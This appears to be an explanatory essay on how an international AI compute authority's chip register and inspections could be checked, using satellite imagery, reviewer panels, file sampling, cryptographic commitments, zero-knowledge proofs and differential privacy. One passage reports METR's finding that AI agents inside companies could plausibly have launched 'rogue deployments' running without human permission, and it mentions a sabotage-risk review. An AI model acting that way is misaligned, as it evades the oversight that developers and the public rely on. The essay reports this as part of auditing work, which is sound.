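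Sales data offers another check on national totals. Koopmanschap and Barten report that Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. Of the rest, Chinese owners hold 1.12 million, and smaller companies and unknown owners hold 3.36 million. These figures can show that a country has declared fewer chips than it has, even when nobody knows where the undeclared ones are. Smuggling weakens the method. Scher and colleagues think 100,000 to 1 million H100s have probably reached China illegally.

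The authority would also have to publish its totals in a common unit. *More Than Meets the AI* (Hanso, 2025) reports that China aimed for a national capacity of 300 exaFLOP (3 × 10²⁰ operations) a second by 2025, measured in 32-bit arithmetic. Most AI training uses shorter numbers, which chips process faster. An H100 is rated at 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers and 1,979 trillion with 8-bit ones, so a government could double or halve its reported total by switching between them. A count of chips by type would be harder to manipulate.

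The two lists also have to stay independent. If Epoch adopted the authority's figures as soon as they appeared, as it reasonably did with SpaceX's, the lists would agree whether or not the register was right. Analysts could avoid this by publishing dated estimates before each release and leaving them unchanged.

A site missing from the authority's list casts doubt first on the government that failed to declare it. It also casts doubt on the inspectors if outsiders reported the site and the authority left it off several updates without giving a reason, or gave a reason that later images contradicted. For example, the authority might say that a hall was empty, and later images might show that its cooling fans had been running for months.

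### What the pictures can't show

Analysts can see that fans are turning because moving blades leave coloured smears in satellite images. Epoch used these smears, along with water vapour and parked cars, to judge when buildings at Huawei's Horinger site in Inner Mongolia began operating. It ruled out one zone of the campus as an AI site because the cooling there was too weak. But it had to infer how many chips were inside, partly from a report that about 76% of the racks in the area were occupied. Horinger has about 18% of the power that Colossus 2 had in June 2026 but only 7% of its computing capacity, so anyone judging by power alone would have greatly overestimated Horinger's computing capacity.

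There are similar uncertainties about data centres in the United States. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* covers the site where the cooling estimate closely matched the permit, but it lists four possible types of chip and marks Google DeepMind's use of the site as "speculative".

It is even harder for outsiders to learn what the chips compute. They know that Anthropic agreed in May 2026 to use all the capacity of Colossus 1 because the companies disclosed it. Satellite images would probably have shown the same building and fans as before. Such images also can't show whether a site is training a banned model or answering customers' questions with an old one. The Federation of American Scientists expects new heat-sensing satellites to show more about which buildings are active, but heat doesn't reveal what the chips are doing. Baker and colleagues would check that with security features inside the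 chips, devices that intercept the data passing between chips, or power sensors in the building. All of these methods require access that outsiders don't have.

The inspectors' own work is just as hard to see. A photograph might show a car at the gate on the day of a visit, but not whether the inspectors opened the racks and compared the serial numbers or just accepted the operator's word. A register could match Epoch's list exactly even if the inspectors who compiled it never went inside.

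### Should the map be public?

Scher and colleagues want chips gathered into known facilities partly so that governments could disable them more easily if a member broke the agreement. The register would therefore also be a list of targets. Scher and colleagues note that the United States and the Soviet Union were careful with similar information in 1991, when the START I treaty required them to exchange the coordinates of their strategic weapons under a classified agreement.

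A public map of the largest sites probably adds little to the danger of attack. Governments with satellites already know where these sites are, and some companies publish the locations themselves. Terrorists and saboteurs have fewer resources, so they might gain more, particularly from labelled images. Epoch's images outline the substations, generators and cooling equipment, which would be more useful than an address to someone trying to shut down a data centre. Small and military sites are also more sensitive, because fewer people know about them.

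Delaying publication helps protect information that goes out of date, such as chip deliveries or which hall is about to open. It does much less to protect locations, since a data centre will still be in the same place a year later. A long delay would also undermine outside scrutiny, because a factory can become a large AI site in four months.

Giving only a rough location won't hide a big site. Epoch found Amazon's buildings from little more than the name of a county. But a rough location could protect a 5 MW site among hundreds of ordinary buildings in a city. The authority could therefore name the large sites that are already public, give regional totals for smaller ones, and include military sites only in a national total. Analysts could leave the labels off their published images and send their suspicions about small sites to the authority first.

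The drawback is that other analysts could not recheck anything kept private. If the authority replied that it had inspected an unnamed site and found nothing, only the person who reported the site would know where to look again. That person might also be unable to buy another image. Epoch gets its high-resolution images from suppliers such as Vantor and Airbus, and governments have already persuaded some satellite companies to withhold images during a war.

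## How could an AI compute authority let its secret records be checked?

An AI compute authority's own files would contain the best evidence of how thoroughly its inspectors had counted a site's chips. They would also contain chip locations, trade secrets and perhaps military secrets. The authority could let a few vetted reviewers read some of the files. It could also publish codes and mathematical proofs that let everyone else check parts of its work without reading the files.

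### What AI companies have shown to reviewers

Outside reviewers of AI companies already handle similar secrets. In February and March 2026, METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. According to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each company gave it access to the company's most capable internal models, including their raw reasoning, and to private information about how the company used and monitored AI. METR wrote a confidential report for each company, let the company decide which secrets could become public, and then published a joint report.

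The companies had no right to approve the joint report. They saw a draft a week before the planned publication date, and METR made only minor changes in response. The report concluded that AI agents inside the companies could plausibly have started small "rogue deployments", in which agents run without human knowledge or permission, though not highly robust ones.

METR acknowledged the pilot's weaknesses. Any company could leave without explanation until it had approved the release of its information. Each could redact or anonymise its secrets, and METR mentioned a redaction only if it thought the missing material was highly relevant to its conclusions. METR wrote that its dependence on good relations with the companies affected which redactions it contested. It sometimes dropped unflattering claims that it could not firmly defend and that mattered little to its assessment.

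The pilot is good evidence that rival companies will show an outsider their secrets and accept a report they can't veto. It is weaker evidence about how they would treat a seriously damaging finding, because a company that expected one could have left the pilot. A treaty would have to prevent the authority from withdrawing from a review in the same way.

### Who appoints the reviewers?

Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China would appoint the authority's director-general. If the director-general chose the reviewers, the two governments would indirectly control the people checking their own inspectorate. The OPCW had a similar problem in 2020, when its director-general put his deputy in charge of the inquiry into the Douma leaks.

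National science academies could nominate the reviewers instead, much as the Royal Society proposed an auditor for VERTIC's commission in 2000. For example, they could nominate 30 people, and each of the two governments could strike out up to five without giving a reason. The authority could then draw six by lot from the 20 or more who remained. Governments need some right to object because a reviewer might be a spy, but limiting the number of objections would stop either government from shaping the whole panel. Some academies are close to their governments, so the nominees would have to come from many countries.

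*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes rules for auditors of AI companies that would also suit this panel. Auditors would disclose their financial ties and wait before moving between auditing and industry. Standard terms would prevent a company from shopping around for a lenient auditor. A separate body, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms, could withdraw an auditor's accreditation. For a compute authority, the waiting period should also cover jobs at the authority and in intelligence services. The panel should get a fixed share of the authority's budget, so that managers can't cut its funding after a bad review.

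### What they may read and publish

The material needed to review inspectors' work is less dangerous than the material needed to audit an AI model. To find out whether inspectors counted the chips at a site properly, a reviewer needs the inspection plan, the inspectors' notes, photographs of serial numbers, and messages between the inspectors and their managers. The reviewer would rarely need the training code and almost never the model.

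When a question does depend on such material, Brundage and colleagues suggest showing it to only part of the audit team, on the company's premises and under a strict confidentiality agreement. They also suggest having an AI system summarise information that is too sensitive to share directly. Someone would then have to check the AI system, and if the authority supplied it, reviewers would be asked to trust the authority's summary of its own files.

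Reviewers should be able to publish their conclusions without the authority's consent. The authority could ask them to remove specific secrets, but readers would need to know that something was missing and whether it mattered. METR has tried ways of doing this with single companies. When METR (2026) assessed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6, it received the unredacted text from Anthropic and discussed the redactions in its public review. For another review, METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version and got answers to more than two dozen questions. In its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, METR tries to mark every conclusion that relies on evidence the public can't see.

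A compute authority could copy this practice and add a time limit. Each redaction might lapse after five years unless an independent panel extended it. If the authority and the reviewers disagreed about redacting a passage, the panel could decide, and the rest of the review could appear in the meantime.

Reviewers with good access can still be deceived. Brundage and colleagues divide audits into four levels of assurance. Today's best audits reach the lowest level, at which auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. Auditors could rule out significant deception only at the highest level, and neither of the top two levels is feasible yet. Reviewers therefore need ways to test the files as well as read them.

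### How many files are enough?

Reviewers can't read every file, but a random sample can tell them a lot. If 5% of inspection files are flawed, each random file has a 95% chance of being sound. The chance that 59 of them include at least one flawed file is:

*1 − 0.95⁵⁹ ≈ 0.95*

The number of files reviewers need to check depends mainly on how common the flaws are. It is almost the same for a total of 2,000 files as for 200,000.

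| Share of files with a flaw | Random files needed for a 95% chance of finding one |
|---|---|
| 10% | 29 |
| 5% | 59 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

This assumes that reviewers recognise every flaw they see. If they notice only half, they need to check 119 files instead of 59. They should also agree beforehand on what counts as a flaw, since a missing photograph is less serious than an invented chip count.

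A random sample is a good way to expose sloppy habits, but it would probably miss a single cover-up. If managers falsified one file out of 10,000, a sample of 59 would have a 0.6% chance of including it. Reviewers should therefore choose some files deliberately, such as those on refused inspections, findings that changed between draft and final version, and sites where the register does not match satellite estimates.

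The authority must not choose the random files itself. The *Demonstrative Verification Report* (2025), from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), describes a way to make such choices in public. A country that had promised to limit its missiles would periodically show that certain silos were empty, and a public random number generator would help pick the silos, so anyone could repeat the selection. An authority could do the same with a numbered list of its files, as long as it fixed the list before anyone knew the random number.

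The authority could still alter the 59 files between the draw and the reviewers' arrival. To prevent that, it has to lock in the content of every file before the draw, which it can do without showing the files to anyone.

### Planting violations

Reading files shows whether inspectors followed their procedures, but not whether the procedures catch cheating. Reviewers could find out by planting violations and counting how many the inspectors detect. With an operator's help, they might put 200 undeclared chips in a declared hall, or alter a training log to show a run over its limit. The inspectors would not know which sites were being used for the test.

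If the inspectors found 16 of 20 planted violations, the authority would publish a detection rate of 80%. With so few tests, the true rate could be anywhere from about 56% to 94%, but even a rough figure would be useful. A similar figure for the IAEA's cameras and seals would help settle the long argument about plutonium accounting.

The rate would probably overstate how well inspectors catch real cheating, because reviewers can plant only the kinds of cheating they have thought of, and a government hiding a data centre may think of others. Inspectors who suspect a test may also work harder than usual. Still, even an imperfect test would improve on the British and Norwegian dismantling exercises, which included no deliberate cheating.

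Planted evidence can also mislead outsiders, as the dispute over an OPCW control sample in the Skripal case showed. A false alarm about AI could be more dangerous, since the MIRI draft allows military force as a last resort. Reviewers would need the power to call off a test as soon as a finding reached anyone other than the inspectors. They would also need a way to prove that they had planted the evidence before anyone found it.

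### Fixing a record without revealing it

A cryptographic commitment can provide that proof, and can also stop the authority from rewriting its files. It works in five steps:

1. An inspector finishes a record, such as "Site 41, 12 March, 20,160 chips counted".
2. A computer adds a long random number to the record and calculates a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered either of them.
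3. The authority publishes the code that day on a public list, or ledger, that it can add to but can't edit. It keeps the record and the random number secret.
4. When a reviewer asks for the record, or when it no longer needs protection, the authority hands over the record and the random number.
5. The reviewer calculates the hash again and compares it with the published code. If they differ, the record isn't the one that the authority committed to.

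Without the random number, someone who knew the site and the date could find the chip count by trying every number from one to a million until the hash matched. The authority also can't cheat by preparing two records with the same hash, because finding such a pair by brute force would take about 2¹²⁸ attempts with a 256-bit hash.

Publishing a separate code for each record reveals how many records there are and when the authority made them. A new code on a quiet day might warn a site that inspectors were interested in it. The authority could reduce this risk by publishing codes in batches at fixed times. It could also combine them into a single code for the whole register by hashing the codes in pairs, then hashing the results in pairs, until only one is left.

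*A Cryptographic Escrow for Treaty Declarations and Step-by-Step Verification* (Philippe, Glaser and Felten, 2019) applies this idea to North Korea, which might refuse to declare its nuclear sites for fear of giving the United States a list of targets. In the paper's scheme, a grid of 151,200 points covers a map of the country, and each point has its own code whether or not it contains a site. North Korea would publish only the single code at the top. If the United States later suspected a particular place, North Korea could reveal the entry for that point, and 18 other codes that link it to the top one, without revealing any other entry.

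An AI compute authority could use the same grid for its chip register. When open-source analysts find a data centre that isn't on the public list, the authority could prove whether the site was already on its secret list. It should probably answer only credible queries, because someone who asked about every point on the grid would learn the location of every secret site.

Commitments can also help enforce release dates, which the IAEA has largely failed to keep. If the authority published a release date beside each code, anyone could see which records were overdue and ask for them by number.

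Some of these codes would have to last for decades, and hash functions can weaken with age. Researchers have already produced two different documents with the same code under SHA-1, an older function. Philippe and colleagues suggest combining several functions, so that the result stays secure if at least one of them does. Combining functions could also help politically, because the United States and China could each contribute one that it trusts.

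### Checking a total without seeing the entries

Outsiders can't add up hashes, so they can't use them to check a published total. A different kind of code, called a Pedersen commitment, makes this possible. For a site with *x* chips, the authority picks a random number *r* and publishes:

*C = gˣ × hʳ*

Here *g* and *h* are fixed public numbers, and the calculation keeps only the remainder after division by a fixed prime. Multiplying two of these codes adds their exponents, so the product is a valid code for the two sites' combined chips.

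For example, let the prime be 23, *g* be 2 and *h* be 3. Site A has 3 chips and the random number 5, which gives 2³ × 3⁵ = 1,944, and dividing that by 23 leaves a remainder of 12. Site B has 4 chips and the random number 2, which gives a remainder of 6. The authority publishes 12 and 6 as the sites' codes. Later it announces a total of 7 chips and reveals that the random numbers also add up to 7. Anyone can multiply 12 by 6 to get 72, which leaves a remainder of 3, and calculate that 2⁷ × 3⁷ also leaves 3. The total therefore matches the two codes, and nobody has learned how many chips each site has. A computer could break codes this small instantly, so real systems use much larger numbers.

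The authority could still lower the total by inventing a site with a negative number of chips. It can use a zero-knowledge proof to show that no site's count is negative. Such a proof shows that a statement about secret data is true without revealing anything else about the data.

The method is easiest to follow for a simpler statement. Suppose one code contains the inspectors' chip count, another contains the operator's declaration, and the authority wants to show that the two numbers match. If they do, dividing one code by the other cancels out *g* and leaves *h* to the power of *d*, the difference between the two random numbers. The authority then has to show that it knows *d* without revealing it:

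1. The authority picks a new random number *k* and publishes *h* to the power of *k*.
2. The checker tosses a coin and asks for either *k* or *k + d*.
3. The authority answers, and the checker tests the answer against the published codes.

If the numbers don't match, the authority can prepare an answer to one of the questions but not both, so the checker catches it half the time. After 20 rounds with a new *k* each time, the chance of fooling the checker is less than one in a million. An honest authority reveals nothing about the chip count, because each answer looks random to anyone who doesn't know both *k* and *d*.

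Similar but longer proofs can show that no site has a negative count, or that every recorded training run stayed below the limit. In many modern systems, a hash function replaces the coin, so the authority can publish one proof that anyone can check at any time.

### Secret court orders and warhead passports

*Practical Accountability of Secret Processes* (Frankle, Park and colleagues, 2018) presents a working system of this type for American surveillance orders. Police ask a judge for an order, the judge may approve it in secret, and a company such as Google then hands over a user's data. Google alone received 27,850 such requests from American law enforcement in 2016. Courts often forget to unseal the orders, so temporary secrecy can become permanent. An earlier paper, *Public Accountability vs. Secret Laws* by Goldwasser and Park, proposed zero-knowledge proofs for cases where even the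 law is secret.

In the system that Frankle and colleagues designed, the judge publishes a commitment to each order and the date when its secrecy expires. The police publish a commitment to their request, with a proof that it matches the order. The company does the same for the data it hands over. If showing which order a request matches would reveal too much, the police can prove only that it matches one of up to 1,000 recent orders.

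Perry and Zhukov later built a similar system for arms control in *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025). Each warhead has a "passport", a chain of commitments that gains a new link each time the warhead is moved or worked on. Every update comes with a proof that it obeys the treaty's rules. The other country can periodically ask to see particular details of past updates.

| | Court orders (2018) | Warhead passports (2025) |
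|---|---|---|
| What a proof shows | A request matches a judge's order | An update obeys the treaty's rules |
| Time to make a proof | A few seconds to a couple of minutes | About 37 minutes, including preparation |
| Time to check it | A few thousandths of a second, or up to a third of a second with 1,000 orders | About 0.02 seconds |
| Size of the proof | 287 bytes | 384 bytes |

Outsiders would need little computing power to check such proofs, and the authority would do most of the computation. If there were 10,000 warhead updates a day, making the proofs would keep about 260 of Perry and Zhukov's test servers busy around the clock. A chip register changes more slowly. If 10,000 sites each had one update every 90 days, and the proofs were similarly complex, three servers would be enough.

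Frankle and colleagues also showed how to calculate a total when no single body may see all the figures. Each judge splits a number into 12 random-looking shares and sends one to each of 12 appeals courts. The courts then calculate the total together, and the individual numbers stay secret as long as one court is honest. The courts' part took less than 20 seconds for 1,000 judges. More complex questions, such as how many judges had issued more than ten orders, took tens of minutes for about 250 judges. Governments that refused to show the authority their military data centres might accept a total calculated this way.

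These are laboratory results. Frankle and colleagues used random data and simulated the judges on one computer. Their proofs depend on a set-up stage that uses secret random numbers, and anyone who kept those numbers could forge proofs. Several institutions can carry out the set-up together, which is safe if at least one of them destroys its part of the secret. In 2018 MIT News reported that Frankle's team was exploring a prototype for real-world use with federal judges. Perry and Zhukov's colleagues demonstrated a warhead-tracking prototype to the US State Department in 2023.

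### False records with valid proofs

No proof can show that a record was true when somebody wrote it. If an inspector writes "20,160 chips counted" without opening the racks, the authority can still commit to that record, include the number in a total and prove that it added the total correctly. Frankle and colleagues acknowledge that technology alone can't force a log to match real events.

Commitments do make lying riskier, because the false record stays on file with a date and nobody can quietly correct it. If a photograph or a whistleblower later contradicts the record, the authority can't pretend it recorded something else. If the OPCW had committed to its Douma drafts and laboratory results in 2018, it could later have shown outsiders exactly what each draft contained and when. But the outsiders would still have had to work out whether the toxicologists were right about chlorine.

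The inspectors and the operator could also each publish a commitment to their own record of a visit on the day it happens, and reviewers could compare the records later. This would expose an inspector who invented a visit, unless the operator colluded. Frankle and colleagues admit that their system has the same weakness when police and a company collude.

Perry and Zhukov argue that governments have strong reasons to keep their own warhead databases accurate, because a mistake could mean losing track of a bomb. Companies probably have a similar reason to keep track of their AI chips, because the hardware is expensive. Reviewers could compare the register with purchase and repair records that the company keeps for its own use. It is harder to check what the chips computed, because a company could run a prohibited training job without keeping an accurate log of it.

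Several groups are designing equipment to record that automatically. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) proposes monitoring the link between a data centre and the outside world, which would produce raw evidence of how the operator used the chips. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) describes hardware that could show a training run met certain limits without revealing its exact size. If such hardware covered nearly everything a data centre did, the operator could also show that no large forbidden run had taken place there.

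Inspectors could also repeat part of a declared computation in a data centre that both sides trust and see whether the results match. Scher and Thiergart call this kind of shared facility "a tall order". They wrote in 2024 that most of the methods they studied needed years of research.

Baker and colleagues treat the search for hidden data centres as a separate task, and a perfect record of declared chips would not help much with it. If reviewers found every file in order, they could conclude that the authority had handled its declared sites properly, but not that it knew about every site.

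### When a total reveals a secret

An accurate total can reveal the figure it is supposed to hide. If a country has one large AI site, the national total is roughly the size of that site. If it has two, each owner can subtract its own chips from the total to learn the size of the other site.

Statistics offices face the same problem with large employers. *Statistics-Friendly Confidentiality Protection for Establishment Data, with Applications to the QCEW* (Webb, Protivash and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of Disneyland, which has about 36,000 employees in one Californian county. To protect individual businesses, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics withholds about 60% of the roughly 3.6 million figures in its quarterly census of jobs and wages. Someone who combined its tables with a state government's might still be able to work out some of the missing figures.

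Differential privacy is a way to publish slightly wrong figures instead of withholding them. The publisher adds random noise, so that any published figure is almost as likely with a particular record as without it. The amount of noise depends on how much one record could change the result:

*noise scale = largest effect of one record ÷ ε*

The publisher chooses ε (epsilon), and a smaller value gives more protection. With the most common type of noise, the average error equals the noise's scale, and 95% of errors are less than three times that scale.

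Adding or removing one inspection changes a count of inspections by 1, so if ε is 0.5, the scale of the noise is 2. An authority that carried out 400 inspections would usually publish a figure between 394 and 406. That figure would be almost as informative as the true count, but readers could not tell from it whether a particular secret visit was included.

A chip total would need far more noise. If one site may hold 500,000 chips, adding or removing it could change the total by that much, so the same ε would require noise with a scale of one million. Even if the authority accepted weaker protection and set ε to 1, the scale would be 500,000. A country with one million chips could then have a published total of 2.4 million, or even a negative total. The same noise would distort a world total less, because even an error of 1.5 million would be about 7% of the roughly 20 million leading AI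 chips in the world.

A standard way to reduce the noise needed is to cap each entry. In an example from NIST, the US standards institute, the publisher of coffee sales counts any latte above $10 as $10, so one sale can never change the total by more than that. But if the authority capped every site at 10,000 chips, the site with 500,000 would add only 10,000 to the total. Publishing often also makes the true figure easier to estimate. If a country's chip count stayed the same and the authority added fresh noise every quarter, anyone could average 25 quarterly figures and reduce the typical error to a fifth.

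Newer methods may need less noise. *PAC to the Future* (2026) notes that the usual amount of noise can make results from small datasets almost useless, and discusses an alternative that adds only as much as the particular data requires. If a country had one dominant site, hiding it completely would be hard with any method.

Webb and colleagues take a more promising approach. They hide only a large business's exact size, since everyone knows the business exists. One version makes two sizes hard to tell apart if their square roots are close. If the square roots could differ by up to 10, a site with 500,000 chips would be hard to tell apart from a site with anywhere from about 486,000 to 514,000. A site with 100 chips would be hard to tell apart from one with anywhere from 0 to 400. Small sites would get a lot of protection relative to their size, while a national total would stay usable.

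This would suit AI chips, because satellite images already show the approximate size of the largest sites. The authority could also publish a range, such as 0.8 to 1.2 million chips, with a zero-knowledge proof that the recorded total is within it. That would be precise enough for outsiders whose own estimates may be wrong by a factor of 1.4.

The authority could also use noise as an excuse. Suppose it missed 12 inspections, published a figure of 4 and said that the difference was noise. Noise with a scale of 2 has less than a 1% chance of lowering a count by 8 or more, but outsiders who saw only the 4 would have no reason to be suspicious. *Verifiable Differential Privacy* (2022) solves this by requiring a zero-knowledge proof that the publisher drew the noise honestly. For most figures about inspectors' performance, the authority could avoid the problem by adding no noise. It would need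 noise only for small categories, such as a type of facility with four sites.

Some governments and companies, including the US Census Bureau, already use differential privacy. But NIST warned in 2025 that a lack of standards made it hard to judge vendors' claims. An authority should therefore publish its method and its value of ε, so that outside statisticians can check whether it has added too little noise to protect anyone or so much that the figures are useless.

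### Which check for which failure?

The authority would need several of these checks, because each one detects a different kind of failure.

| Failure | Check | Data exposed | Remaining gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inspectors often skip steps | Reviewers read 59 random files | Those files, to the reviewers only | Rare flaws, and flaws that reviewers don't recognise |
| Inspectors follow the rules but miss cheating | Reviewers plant violations | The detection rate | Methods of cheating that reviewers haven't thought of |
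| Managers rewrite a finding | The authority commits to each record on the day | The number and timing of records | Records that were false from the start, or that nobody made |
| The register leaves out a site that outsiders have found | The authority reveals one point on the grid | Whether that site was on the register | Sites too small for outsiders to find |
| A published total doesn't match the records | Zero-knowledge proof | The total | False records and hidden data centres |
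| A total reveals the size of one site | Noise, or a range with a proof | An approximate total | The approximate size of a dominant site |
| Managers try to suppress a critical review | Reviewers publish without consent and mark redactions | The reviewers' conclusions | Reviewers who soften their findings to keep good relations |
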